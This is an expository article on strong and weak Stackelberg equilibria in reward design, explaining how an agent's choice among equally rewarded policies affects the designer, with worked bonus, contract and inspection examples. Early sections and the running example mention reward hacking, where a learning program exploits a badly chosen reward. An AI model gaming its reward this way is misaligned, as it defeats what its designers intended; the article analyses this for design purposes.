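# Strong and weak Stackelberg equilibrium in reward design: how an agent's choice among equally rewarded policies helps or harms the designer

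## The designer, the agent and the tie

Reward design is the problem of choosing a reward so that an agent that maximizes it also brings about what the designer wants. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Game theorists model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower observes that move and makes its best reply. The designer is the leader, whose move is to choose the reward, and the agent is the follower.

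When two policies earn the agent the same maximum reward but the designer values them differently, the designer's result depends on which one the agent picks, and the reward doesn't determine that choice. Game theory has two standard assumptions about how the agent breaks the tie. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the agent picks the tied policy that is best for the designer, and in a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, it picks the one that is worst for the designer.

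### Two steps and two standards

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives a classroom example. If a teacher bases grades on the final exam alone, students may skip their homework and cram the night before. Counting homework and attendance as well gives the same students a reason to study regularly. The students want good grades in both cases, and only the grading policy, which the teacher sets first, has changed. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, has a similar problem. If the designer rewards the wrong thing, the program may score highly in a way that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In Stackelberg terms, the program has responded correctly to a badly chosen reward.

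The agent maximises the reward it receives, but the designer cares about something else, such as whether the students learn. The designer does not have to use that goal as the reward.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, analyse this for a language model. The leader supplies a reward model that scores answers, and the follower is the language model, which shifts towards higher-scoring answers but is penalised for drifting from its original behaviour. Suppose it originally gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time, and the user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the leader uses those values as the reward, the neutral answer appears about 23% of the time, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the leader instead scores the left-leaning answer 0 and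 the neutral one 3, the neutral answer appears about 69% of the time. The average, still counted in the user's own values, rises to 1.69, even though the reward exaggerates the user's preference.

Ties cannot arise in that model, because the penalty for drifting leaves the language model exactly one best policy for each reward. Without the penalty, the agent maximises only reward, and several policies may be equally good.

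### Policies, best responses and ties

The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. It consists of the situations the agent can be in (the states), the actions available to it, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. The agent's total reward is the sum of its rewards over time, often discounted so that later rewards count for less.

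Write x for the designer's choice of reward and y for the agent's policy. Let R(x, y) be the total reward the agent earns, and U(x, y) what the designer gets. The best-response set is then

BR(x) = all policies y for which R(x, y) is as large as it can be.

Reinforcement learning researchers call its members optimal policies. The two fields often use different terms for the same thing. For example, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which translates between the two vocabularies, treats best response and greedy policy improvement (switching to whatever action currently looks best) as the same operation.

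A tie is a best-response set with more than one policy in it. It is harmful only if the designer values the tied policies differently. Many ties are harmless, such as when two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, and so produce the same results. Wu and colleagues remove these cases by describing behaviour through an occupancy measure, a discounted count of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Several policies can have the same occupancy measure, and both players' totals depend only on that measure.

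One of their examples has such a tie on a four-by-four grid. The agent can walk to a goal worth 3 or one worth 2, and the designer can place up to 1 unit of extra reward on a square along the way to the lesser goal. The designer gets 1 if the agent reaches that square and 0 otherwise. With the full unit in place, the route through the bonus square earns the agent 1 + 2 = 3, the same as the route to the other goal. The agent is then indifferent between the two routes, and the designer gets 1 or 0 depending on which one the agent takes.

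### Two values for the same reward

In a lecture note, Kroer (2022), in *Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games*, first writes the leader's problem in the obvious way: choose x to maximise U(x, y), where y belongs to BR(x). He then invites his students to find the flaw. When BR(x) holds several replies and U differs among them, the problem does not specify which reply to count. It needs a tie-breaking rule, and the two extreme rules attach two numbers to every reward:

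optimistic value of x = max over y in BR(x) of U(x, y)

pessimistic value of x = min over y in BR(x) of U(x, y)

The agent is fully rational in both formulas. Even under the pessimistic rule, it takes an option that harms the designer only when no other option would earn it more reward. When there is no harmful tie, the two formulas give the same value.

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium pairs a reward that maximises the optimistic value with the favourable reply, while a weak one pairs a reward that maximises the pessimistic value with the unfavourable reply. The tie-breaking rule has to cover every reward the designer might set, including the ones the designer rejects. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines the follower's strategy as a function that assigns a best response to each possible move of the leader.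 The leader's move must then be the best one against that whole function. If the function treats ties differently, the leader may have reason to change its move.

A four-outcome game in Caruso, Lignola and Morgan (2019), in *Regularization and Approximation Methods in Stackelberg Games and Bilevel Optimization*, has exactly this effect. The leader chooses T or B, and the follower answers Q or R. The follower's own payoff is the same in all four outcomes, so both answers are always best responses. The numbers for the leader are costs, which makes small ones good:

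| Leader's move | Cost if the follower answers Q | Cost if the follower answers R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 |

An optimistic leader plays B and expects to pay 1. A pessimistic leader plays T, which rules out paying more than 3. If the optimist has misjudged the follower, the bill is 4, worse than anything that could have happened under T. The choice of assumption therefore affects what the leader does as well as what the leader expects. (Caruso and his co-authors use a slightly looser definition of the weak equilibrium, in which the cautious move may go with any best response, so T followed by Q also qualifies.)

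A leader who knows something about the follower's habits can instead assign a probability to each tied reply and maximise its average payoff. Caruso and colleagues call this the intermediate Stackelberg problem and trace it to work by Mallozzi and Morgan in the 1990s. Its value always falls between the optimistic and pessimistic values, but a leader can use it only with some grounds for the probabilities.

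### Where the names come from

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the leader and the follower in a 1934 book about two firms that choose their output one after the other. In the textbook version of his model, with a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per unit, the follower has a single most profitable output for each output the leader might choose. There are no ties, so the leader can predict the follower's choice exactly.

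Leitmann's *On generalized Stackelberg strategies* (1978) extended the idea to a follower with several rational replies. His generalised strategy guarantees the leader a maximum cost, whichever rational reply the follower chooses, which is the pessimistic case. Caruso and colleagues trace the words "weak" and "strong" to *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games* (Breton, Alj and Haurie, 1988). *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) credits Leitmann with both types of equilibrium, although his abstract describes only the guarantee against the worst reply.

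In bilevel optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with one optimisation problem nested inside another, the strong Stackelberg problem is called optimistic and the weak one pessimistic (Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan, 2024, *Lower Stackelberg equilibria*). These names are less likely to mislead, since "strong" might suggest a stronger guarantee, whereas the strong equilibrium relies on the agent choosing in the designer's favour.

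### A bonus of exactly 1

A game with two policies is enough to show the difficulty. G is the policy the designer wants. B is an exploit, a policy that scores well in a way the designer did not intend. Without a bonus, the agent gets a reward of 2 from G and 3 from B. The designer can add a bonus x ≥ 0 to the reward for G. G is worth 10 to the designer, so if the agent plays G, the designer gets 10 − x. If the agent plays B, the designer gets 0 and gives no bonus.

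Designers usually cannot raise rewards without limit, even when the agent is a program and a reward is only a number. Wu and colleagues give their leader a fixed budget to spread over the states. Wang and colleagues cap the reward because very large rewards let the language model move far from its original behaviour and can themselves cause reward hacking. Subtracting x from the designer's payoff is a simple way to make larger bonuses less attractive.

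The agent compares 2 + x with 3.

If x is below 1, B earns the agent more than G, so the agent plays B. For example, a bonus of 0.9 raises G's reward to 2.9, still below B's 3, and the designer gets 0, the same as with no bonus.

If x is exactly 1, G and B both earn 3, so the best-response set contains both and every policy that chooses between them at random. The designer gets 10 − 1 = 9 if the agent plays G and 0 if it plays B, so the optimistic value is 9 and the pessimistic value is 0. An agent that plays G with probability p gives the designer 9p on average.

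If x is above 1, the agent earns more from G, so it plays G and the designer gets 10 − x. The agent has only one best response, so the two values are equal again.

| Bonus x | Agent earns from G | Agent earns from B | Agent plays | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | G or B | 9 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 3.01 | 3 | G | 8.99 | 8.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | G | 8 | 8 |

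The optimistic value is highest at x = 1, so the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a bonus of 1 with the agent playing G. A designer who uses the pessimistic value must set the bonus above 1 and has no best choice, because a slightly smaller bonus that is still above 1 always gives the designer a slightly higher value. The third row suggests a practical compromise in which the designer gives up 0.01 so that the agent prefers G by a small margin.

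In the second row, where x = 1, the agent earns 3 whatever it does, while the designer gets either 9 or nothing. The designer has to make an assumption about which policy the agent will choose, because the rationality of the two players does not settle it. Game theorists often require subgame perfection, meaning that each player must act optimally from every point in the game onwards, but Kiekintveld and his co-authors note that even this fails to single out one solution when the follower is indifferent. Researchers who assume that ties are broken in the designer's favour are not necessarily predicting that this will happen. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), which studies a player who tries to profit from an opponent's learning algorithm, resolves ties in that player's favour to define a benchmark, and adds that this does not assert that the algorithm would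 choose the preferred reply.

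## The case for assuming that ties fall in the designer's favour

In the running example, a designer who offers a bonus of exactly 1 and counts on the agent to play G expects to get 9. The agent need not play G. But the designer can get almost 9 without relying on the agent to break the tie in the designer's favour, and most of the case for the optimistic assumption rests on this.

### A nudge of 0.001

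With a bonus of 1.001, the agent earns 3.001 from G and 3 from B, so it chooses G and the designer gets 8.999, however the agent breaks ties. Setting the bonus even closer to 1, but still above it, brings the designer's payoff closer to 9. On this view, "a bonus of 1, with the tie going to G" is shorthand for a bonus very slightly above 1, which lets the theorist avoid carrying a tiny extra term through every calculation.

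Economists who study contracts make the same assumption. In their standard model, a principal cannot see what an agent does and so pays according to the outcome. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, call tie-breaking in the principal's favour the canonical rule, and justify it on the grounds that a small change in payment would make the agent strictly prefer the action the principal wants.

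Their running example contains such a tie. The agent can do nothing, work at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2. Ordinary work brings the principal 7 half the time and 1 otherwise. Hard work raises the chance of 7 to five in six. The best contract pays the agent 3 if the outcome is worth 7, and nothing otherwise. Ordinary work then earns the agent 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and hard work earns it 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The principal gets 3.5 from hard work but only 2.5 from ordinary work. If the principal pays 3.03 instead of 3, the agent prefers hard work, which earns it 0.525 rather than 0.515. The principal then gets 3.475, so breaking the tie costs it 0.025.

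The best contract produces a tie because, if the agent strictly preferred hard work, the principal could cut the payment until that preference disappeared. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Ambiguous Contracts* that an optimal contract in this model always leaves the agent indifferent. A designer who looks for the smallest sufficient reward will therefore keep running into ties, even if ties are uncommon among rewards in general.

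The nudge to break ties takes more care when the agent makes a series of choices. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study a designer with a limited budget of bonuses. They assume favourable ties, admit that this makes their results less general, and offer a small extra bonus as the remedy. Giving the same bonus for every wanted action could backfire, because an agent that strays at one state loses the bonus there but might reach a longer branch of the task and collect several others. They therefore make each bonus larger than the total of all later bonuses on any route. With three choices to go, for instance, the bonuses are 4δ, 2δ and δ, so an agent that strays at the first choice loses 4δ and can recover at most 3δ. The designer can make δ as small as it likes. Their proof covers tasks in which the agent never returns to an earlier state,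 and it requires one of the tied policies to be strictly better for the designer than all the others.

Some experimental evidence suggests that small nudges reduce the leader's payoff only slightly. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) compares the leader's optimistic payoff with its payoff from solutions that hold up under any tie-breaking, at several sizes of safety margin. The follower's payoffs lay between −1 and 1, and each figure is an average over 100 runs. At margins up to 0.001, the leader kept its full optimistic payoff, to two decimal places. At 0.01 it kept 97 or 98%. At 0.1 it kept between 61 and 79%, depending on the setting, and in one setting 9 of the 100 runs had no solution. In these games, the optimistic payoff was close to what a cautious leader could get, as long as a margin of about 0.01 was enough.

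### Why the designer's choice is optimal only if the agent plays G

Game theorists have a second argument, which does not depend on treating the tie as shorthand. It starts from subgame perfection. In the running example, this means that the agent's plan must be a best response to every bonus the designer could set, even those the designer doesn't choose, and that the designer's bonus must be the best one given that plan.

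The only open question about the agent is what it does at a bonus of exactly 1. Suppose it plays G there with probability p = 0.9. A bonus of 1 then brings the designer 8.1 on average, while a bonus of 1.1 brings 8.9. As with the pessimistic value, the designer should offer more than 1, but no bonus above 1 is best, so the two plans cannot form an equilibrium.

The same thing happens for every p below 1. A bonus of 1 + e brings 9 − e, which is more than 9p whenever e is smaller than 9(1 − p). A best bonus exists only if p equals 1, because a bonus of 1 then brings the full 9 and every other bonus brings less. The game therefore has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, and in it the agent plays G at the tie. This doesn't require the agent to be kind, since G is the only choice at the tie that is consistent with the designer having chosen optimally.

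An inspection game that Kroer works through has the same structure, with a probability in place of the bonus. An inspector wants to deter cheating, but inspections cost something. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Inspectee cheats | Inspectee complies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −6, −9 | −1, 0 |
| Do not inspect | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector commits to inspecting with probability q, cheating earns the inspectee 1 − 10q on average and compliance earns it 0. The two are tied at q = 0.1, where the inspector gets −0.1 if the inspectee complies and −9.6 if it cheats. If the inspectee cheats at the tie with any positive probability, the inspector does better by inspecting slightly more than 10% of the time, and better still by halving the excess, and so on without end. An optimal inspection rate therefore exists only if the inspectee always complies at the tie.

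In simultaneous play, where neither side can commit, the only equilibrium again has the inspector inspecting 10% of the time, but the inspectee now cheats one time in five, and the inspector gets −2. The inspection rate and the inspectee's indifference are the same in both versions, so the whole difference between −2 and −0.1 comes from how the inspectee breaks the tie. But an inspector who commits to a rate of 11% gets −0.11 without having to assume that ties fall in its favour.

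The argument requires the leader to have a better move available when the follower breaks a tie against it. The leader has no such move in the four-outcome game of the previous section, where the follower is indifferent whatever the leader does, so several equilibria survive. In finite games where the leader can randomise, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in generic games (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*). *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), which builds on their work, stresses that the leader can guarantee the lower end of the interval, and treats the question of the follower's ties as settled by that result.

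The argument also requires bonuses to be infinitely divisible. If they come in steps of 0.01, an agent may play B at a bonus of 1, and the designer's best reply is to pay 1.01 and get 8.99. The agent's and designer's plans are both optimal, so this is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the designer avoids an unfavourable tie. Subgame perfection therefore no longer determines what the agent does at the tie. But the designer cares about the payoff, and subgame perfection still determines that to within 0.01 of 9.

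### The generic-value theorem

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that the near-equality in the running example also holds in almost every finite two-player game. Each player has a finite list of actions, and the leader may commit to a mixed strategy σ, which assigns a probability to each of its actions. The theorem compares the highest leader payoff, H, with the lowest leader payoff, L. H is the largest optimistic value of any σ, and L is the supremum of the pessimistic values, meaning the level that they can approach but not exceed. In the running example both are 9, although no single bonus has a pessimistic value of 9.

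Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, restate Proposition 11 of the 2010 paper as the claim that H = L for every pair of payoff functions, one for each player, in some dense set. "Dense" means that an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can turn any game into one where H = L. Density alone is a fairly weak claim, since the fractions are dense among the real numbers and yet a number drawn at random is almost never a fraction. They add that the set can have full measure, so that games with H above L have probability zero when payoffs come from a continuous distribution. They found no reference that states this explicitly, but they take it to be implicit in von Stengel and Zamir's definition of "generic".

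In almost every game, for any ε > 0, the leader can make a commitment that yields at least H − ε, whichever best response the follower chooses.

The proof uses a general form of the same nudge. Let σ\* be the optimistic leader's best commitment, and let j be the follower's reply that yields H. Suppose there is another commitment τ, possibly a bad one for the leader, against which j earns the follower at least m > 0 more than any other reply. The leader plays τ with a small probability t and σ\* the rest of the time.

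Against σ\*, j is at least as good for the follower as any other reply, and against τ it is better by at least m. The follower's payoff against the mixture is the weighted average of the two, so j comes out ahead by at least tm. It is the only best response, and no tie remains. The leader gets

(1 − t)H + tU(τ, j)

where U(τ, j) is the leader's payoff when j answers τ. The total approaches H as t shrinks towards 0. Since nothing is tied, this is the leader's pessimistic value as well as its optimistic one. L therefore cannot be lower than H, and by definition it cannot be higher.

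In the inspection game, σ\* is to inspect 10% of the time, and τ can be to always inspect, which makes compliance better for the inspectee by 9. If t is 1%, the inspector inspects 10.9% of the time, compliance is better for the inspectee by 0.09, and the inspector gets −0.109 instead of −0.1.

The remaining step is to show that τ exists. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* identifies two obstacles. Two replies may earn the follower the same payoff against everything the leader can do, or another reply may weakly dominate j, meaning it is never worse for the follower than j and is sometimes better. If either obstacle is present, j can be a best response to σ\* only if some of the follower's payoffs are exactly equal, which happens with probability zero when payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution.

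Much of this applies to reward design. The proof requires that the leader can blend two commitments and that the follower's payoff from each reply varies linearly with the blend. A designer who can set any reward between two permitted ones can blend them in this way, and the agent's payoff from each policy varies linearly because it is a weighted sum of the rewards along the way. For example, blending bonuses of 1 and 2 in proportions of 999 to 1 gives a bonus of 1.001.

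The "almost every game" condition transfers less easily to reward design because it describes payoffs drawn freely at random. A designer often has only a few adjustable rewards in a fixed environment, where a suitable τ may not exist. The theorem is also about how much the leader can get, not about the optimal commitment itself. Bulinski and colleagues prove that if the optimal commitment involves randomising, it is almost always exposed to a harmful tie.

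### One linear program for each reply

Assuming favourable ties also makes the designer's problem easier to state and to solve. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium exists in every finite game. In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm published a simple method for finding one.

The method fixes one of the follower's actions, say j, and asks which commitment is best for the leader among those that make j a best response. With σ(i) for the probability of the leader's action i, U for the leader's payoff and R for the follower's, the problem is

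maximise the sum over i of σ(i)U(i, j)

subject to: the sum over i of σ(i)R(i, j) ≥ the sum over i of σ(i)R(i, k), for every other reply k

where the probabilities σ(i) are not negative and add up to 1. Everything in it is linear, so standard software solves it quickly. The leader repeats the exercise for each of the follower's actions and keeps the best result. As Kroer points out, this also proves that the equilibrium exists. Some reply is a best response to something, so at least one of the programs has a solution, and the leader has only finitely many results to compare.

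The inspection game has one program for each of the agent's actions. For "comply", the inspector maximises −q subject to 0 ≥ 1 − 10q, which gives an inspection rate of 10% and a payoff of −0.1. For "cheat", the inspector maximises −10 + 4q subject to 1 − 10q ≥ 0, which gives the same rate and a payoff of −9.6. The inspector chooses the first solution because its payoff is higher, but would get −9.6 at the same rate if the agent broke the tie by cheating.

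The program is optimistic because its constraints use ≥, which allows j to tie with the alternatives. A strict > would exclude the edge of the permitted region, where the best point in this game lies, so the program for "comply" would have no solution.

A related method, in Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merges the separate programs into one. Grossman and Hart devised a similar method for the contract problem in 1983. For each action, the principal solves a linear program to find the cheapest payments that make that action a best response. It then picks the action that leaves it with the most after those payments.

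With one follower, computational speed is only a weak reason to prefer the optimistic version. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018) note in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* that efficient methods based on linear programming exist for the pessimistic version too. Unlike the pessimistic version, the optimistic version guarantees that an optimum exists.

Even with this assumption, reward design is hard when the agent faces a Markov decision process. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so solving a separate program for each policy is impractical. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) showed that finding the best rewards is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove the same for their version by constructing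 a task made of separate choices, each of which the designer can induce with its own bonus. Picking the most valuable set of choices within a budget is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem. The assumption still simplifies the model here, because the bonus needed for each choice is exactly the amount that leaves the agent indifferent.

### How the assumption enters the formulas

Many papers adopt the optimistic view through the way they write the problem down. Wu and colleagues first state reward design as

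maximise U(x, m) over x and m, subject to m in BR(x)

where x is the designer's allocation of rewards and m is the agent's behaviour. The designer appears to choose both. The constraint limits m to best responses, but when there are several of them the maximisation picks the one that the designer likes best. Wu and his co-authors point this out themselves, and then go on to look for a solution that does without it.

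Contract theorists make the tie-breaking more explicit. In *Ambiguous Contracts*, a contract consists of a payment rule and a recommended action, and the agent follows the recommendation if no other action would earn it more. The principal can therefore settle every tie by recommending the action it prefers. This reasonably describes an employee who is told what the employer wants and has no reason to do otherwise. It describes an agent that receives only a numerical reward less well, because the recommendation would have to reach that agent some other way.

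### What the nudge has to do

All of these arguments depend on the nudge, or on an assumption that the nudge is supposed to justify. The designer therefore needs a nudge that is available, small and in the right direction.

The designer may not have enough budget to nudge the agent with a small change in rewards that breaks the tie. In an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the agent's favourite route earns it 8 and brings the designer 2, while another route earns the agent 7 and brings the designer 3.5. The designer spends its whole budget of 1 on the second route, which creates a tie at 8. This is optimal if the agent then chooses the second route, but the designer has nothing left to break the tie. Some other ties could not be broken even with an unlimited budget. Wu and colleagues call the nudge a folklore solution and add that it was unclear how an algorithm should work out which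 small change to make.

A small nudge keeps the designer's loss small, but it must be large enough for the agent to respond to. An agent that maximises its reward only to within 0.01 may treat rewards of 3.001 and 3 as equal, and the designer then depends again on how the agent breaks ties.

Finally, the designer has to know where the tie is and which policy to favour. If B earns the agent 3.002 rather than 3, a bonus of 1.001 leaves B ahead by 0.001, and the designer gets 0 instead of 8.999. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen list this kind of dependence among the drawbacks of optimal contracts, which require exact knowledge of the agent's costs and the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and are sensitive to small errors in either.

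## The case for assuming the worst, and why a best reward may then not exist

A nudge helps only if the designer makes it. At a bonus of exactly 1, the agent is still free to play B. A designer who assumes the worst therefore judges each reward by its pessimistic value. Assuming the worst leads to sensible bonuses, but it also creates a mathematical difficulty, because no bonus in the running example is then best.

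### What the designer can guarantee

The designer does not control which of the tied policies the agent chooses. Without other information about the agent, the designer can count only on the pessimistic value. Caruso and colleagues use the term "security value" for the best level a leader can guarantee in this way.

The worst case matters even if the agent isn't hostile, because an agent that breaks ties by tossing a coin or taking the first policy on a list may also play B. How often trained agents do so is an empirical question. In the running example, the designer can guard against B by raising the bonus from 1 to 1.01. This lowers the designer's payoff by 0.01 if the agent would have played G anyway, and raises it by 8.99 if the agent would have played B. The increase improves the designer's expected payoff if the chance of B is more than about 1 in 900.

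The agent earns 3 whether it plays G or B at the tie, so it has no reason to play G just so that an equilibrium exists. An optimist can point out that the agent plays G at the tie in the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, but this follows from requiring the designer's bonus to be optimal. If the agent plays B at the tie, the designer has no optimal bonus.

Sinha (2026) points out in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* that the existence of an optimistic equilibrium does not by itself justify favourable tie-breaking. In one of his examples, the follower chooses between two actions, a and b. It strictly prefers b if the leader plays its own first action less than half the time, strictly prefers a if the leader plays it more than half the time, and is indifferent at exactly one half. The leader dislikes risk and would like the follower to randomise evenly, which is worth 1/2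 to the leader, while either action played for certain is worth 1/4. The optimistic value is therefore 1/2, but the follower randomises only at the tie. If the leader moves even slightly away from one half, the follower plays a or b for certain and the leader gets 1/4, so optimism cannot be defended here on the grounds that a small nudge would secure nearly the optimistic value.

Both assumptions can also give badly wrong forecasts when the leader overlooks a slight preference of the follower's. Caruso and colleagues give an example for each. In one, an optimistic leader expects a cost of 0 from an indifferent follower, but the cost is 1 if the follower has even a minute preference against the leader's interest. In the other, a pessimistic leader expects a cost of 0, but a minute preference in the leader's favour lowers it to almost −2. The pessimist's mistake is safer because the result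 is better than the forecast, but it can still mean missing a lower cost. In the four-outcome game of the first section, the pessimist plays T and incurs a cost of at least 2, when B might have led to a cost of only 1.

### No bonus is best

Suppose that the designer can offer any bonus from 0 to 5. (The upper limit changes nothing here, but it rules out one possible explanation for what follows.) The pessimistic value of a bonus x is

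P(x) = 0 if x ≤ 1

P(x) = 10 − x if x > 1

A bonus of 1 + e gives P(x) = 9 − e for any small positive e, so the designer can get as close to 9 as they like. No bonus gives exactly 9, because bonuses up to 1 give 0 and bonuses above 1 give less than 9. Therefore 9 is the supremum of the pessimistic values but not their maximum.

Like the inspector in the previous section, the designer can improve on any bonus above 1 by halving its excess over 1. Repeated halving brings the guarantee closer to 9, but at a bonus of exactly 1 the guarantee is 0.

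*Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games* (Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya, 2026) gives an example with almost the same structure as the running example. The leader chooses a number z between 0 and 1, and the follower then chooses a number p in the same range. The follower earns zp and the leader gets p − z. If z is above 0, the follower chooses p = 1 and the leader gets 1 − z, so the leader wants z to be as small as possible. But at z = 0 the follower earns nothing whatever it does, and in the worst case it chooses p = 0, which leaves the leader with 0. The leader's guarantee therefore approaches 1 as z shrinks towards 0, but no choice of z achieves it. In the running example, z is the part of the bonus above 1 and p is the probability that the agent plays G.

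The designer cannot guarantee a payoff of 9, but a bonus of 1 brings exactly 9 if the agent plays G. Deepan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the payoffs are continuous and the ranges of choice are closed and bounded, some decision by the leader, paired with some best response to it, yields exactly the supremum of the pessimistic values. As the cautious designer lowers the bonus towards 1, it therefore approaches the optimist's solution, where the payoff of 9 depends on the agent choosing G.

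### Why the worst case can drop at a boundary

A standard theorem guarantees that a continuous function on a closed and bounded range reaches its maximum. In the running example, the bonus runs from 0 to 5, the probability of G runs from 0 to 1, and both players' payoffs change continuously with both numbers. But the designer's worst-case payoff is discontinuous at a bonus of 1 because the agent's best-response set changes there. The set contains only B for bonuses below 1, only G for bonuses above 1, and both policies and every mixture of them at 1.

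A best-response set can grow suddenly like this, but it cannot suddenly lose a policy that was a best response all the way up to the boundary. To see why, take a sequence of rewards x₁, x₂, … that approaches x, and let y₁, y₂, … be best responses to them that approach a policy y. For every alternative policy w,

R(xₙ, yₙ) ≥ R(xₙ, w)

Because R is continuous, the inequality also holds in the limit, so R(x, y) ≥ R(x, w). This is true for every alternative w, so y is a best response to x. At a bonus of 1, the set of best responses must therefore contain both B, the limit from below, and G, the limit from above.

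The optimistic value is a maximum over this set. At the boundary, the set contains every limit of nearby best responses, so its best member is at least as good for the designer as any of those limits. The optimistic value can therefore jump up at the boundary but not down, and if a designer follows a series of improving rewards to its limit, the value there is at least as high as the values leading up to it. In the running example, the limit is a bonus of 1, where the optimistic value is 9.

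The pessimistic value is the designer's lowest value among the policies that are optimal for the agent. At a boundary, where more policies become optimal, this minimum can jump down but not up. If it jumps down at the limit of a sequence of rewards that are each better for the designer than the last, no best reward exists.

Mathematicians call these properties upper and lower semicontinuity, and apply both terms to numbers and to sets. A number that depends on x is upper semicontinuous if it can jump up at a point but not down, and lower semicontinuous if it can jump down but not up. An upper semicontinuous number always has a maximum over a closed and bounded range of x, but a lower semicontinuous one may not. A set that depends on x is upper semicontinuous if it can suddenly grow at a point but not shrink, and lower semicontinuous if it can suddenly shrink but not grow. *Introduction to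 Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2024) illustrates the difference with two sets that depend on a number t between 0 and 1. The first contains only 0 until t reaches 1, when it expands to all the numbers from 0 to 1, so it is upper but not lower semicontinuous. The second contains all those numbers until t reaches 1, when it shrinks to only 0, so it is lower but not upper semicontinuous. The running example's best-response set behaves like the first.

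The standard way to guarantee a pessimistic optimum is to assume that the best-response set is lower semicontinuous as well, so that it cannot suddenly grow. More exactly, every best response to x must be the limit of best responses to the rewards along any sequence that approaches x. The proof is short:

1. Take rewards xₙ whose pessimistic values approach the supremum v. Since the range is closed and bounded, some of them approach a permitted reward x\*.
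2. Let y\* be the best response to x\* that is worst for the designer, so that P(x\*) = U(x\*, y\*).
3. By lower semicontinuity, there are best responses yₙ to xₙ that approach y\*.
4. P(xₙ) is the worst case at xₙ, so it is at most U(xₙ, yₙ). In the limit, v ≤ U(x\*, y\*) = P(x\*).

P(x\*) cannot exceed v either, so x\* is a best reward. In the running example, the proof fails at step 3. The worst reply to a bonus of 1 is B, but neither B nor any policy close to it is a best response to any bonus above 1.

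*A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) gives the usual existence theorems for the optimistic and pessimistic problems. Both require smooth payoffs and constraints and a closed, bounded region of possible choices. The optimistic theorem also requires a technical condition on the constraints, while the pessimistic one requires the best-response set to be lower semicontinuous at every choice the leader could make. Deepan and colleagues show that it is enough for lower semicontinuity to hold at the point that the leader's improving choices approach.

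This property is still a strong requirement in reward design. It holds when the agent always has exactly one best response, as the language model in the first section did because of the penalty for drifting. Salas proves that it also holds in a linear setting where the follower's objective is fixed and the leader only shifts the limits on what the follower may do. A reward designer instead changes the rewards and leaves the agent's options fixed. If the agent has finitely many deterministic policies (policies without random choices), the property fails wherever an arbitrarily small change in reward can remove one of the tied policies from the best-response set. The optimist hopes to break these same ties with such a change.

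### When a best reward exists anyway

Lower semicontinuity is sufficient for a best reward but not necessary. Many reward-design problems have one for a simpler reason.

Suppose the designer cares only about which policy the agent plays, not about the reward that induces it, and the agent's task has finitely many states and actions. Then there are finitely many deterministic policies, though the number may be huge. For example, a task with 16 states and 4 actions in each has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion.

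The designer's payoff from a random mixture of tied policies is an average of its payoffs from the policies in the mixture, so a mixture is never worse for the designer than the worst deterministic policy in it. The pessimistic value of any reward is therefore the designer's payoff from some deterministic policy. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the achievable pessimistic values include a largest one, and any reward that achieves it is a best reward.

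Removing the cost of the bonus has this effect in the running example. If G is worth 10 to the designer whatever the bonus, the pessimistic value is 0 for bonuses up to and including 1, and 10 for every bonus above 1. The tie at 1 still harms the designer, and the best-response set still grows suddenly there, but the designer gains nothing by moving the bonus closer to 1. Bonuses of 1.001 and 2 are both optimal.

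When there are finitely many deterministic policies, then, a best reward can fail to exist only if the designer's payoff also depends on the reward itself, usually because the designer pays for it. An employer pays wages out of its own profit, so the contract example in the previous section has the same problem as the bonus. Payments slightly above 3 guarantee the principal almost 3.5, but no contract guarantees exactly 3.5. A designer who rewards a program with numbers that cost nothing does not have this problem.

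A best reward can exist and still be worth little. In the grid example of Wu and colleagues, the designer has a fixed budget of one unit and no penalty for using it. Even the full unit only creates a tie, so the pessimistic value is 0 for every placement. All placements are equally bad, which makes any of them a best reward, while the optimistic value is still 1.

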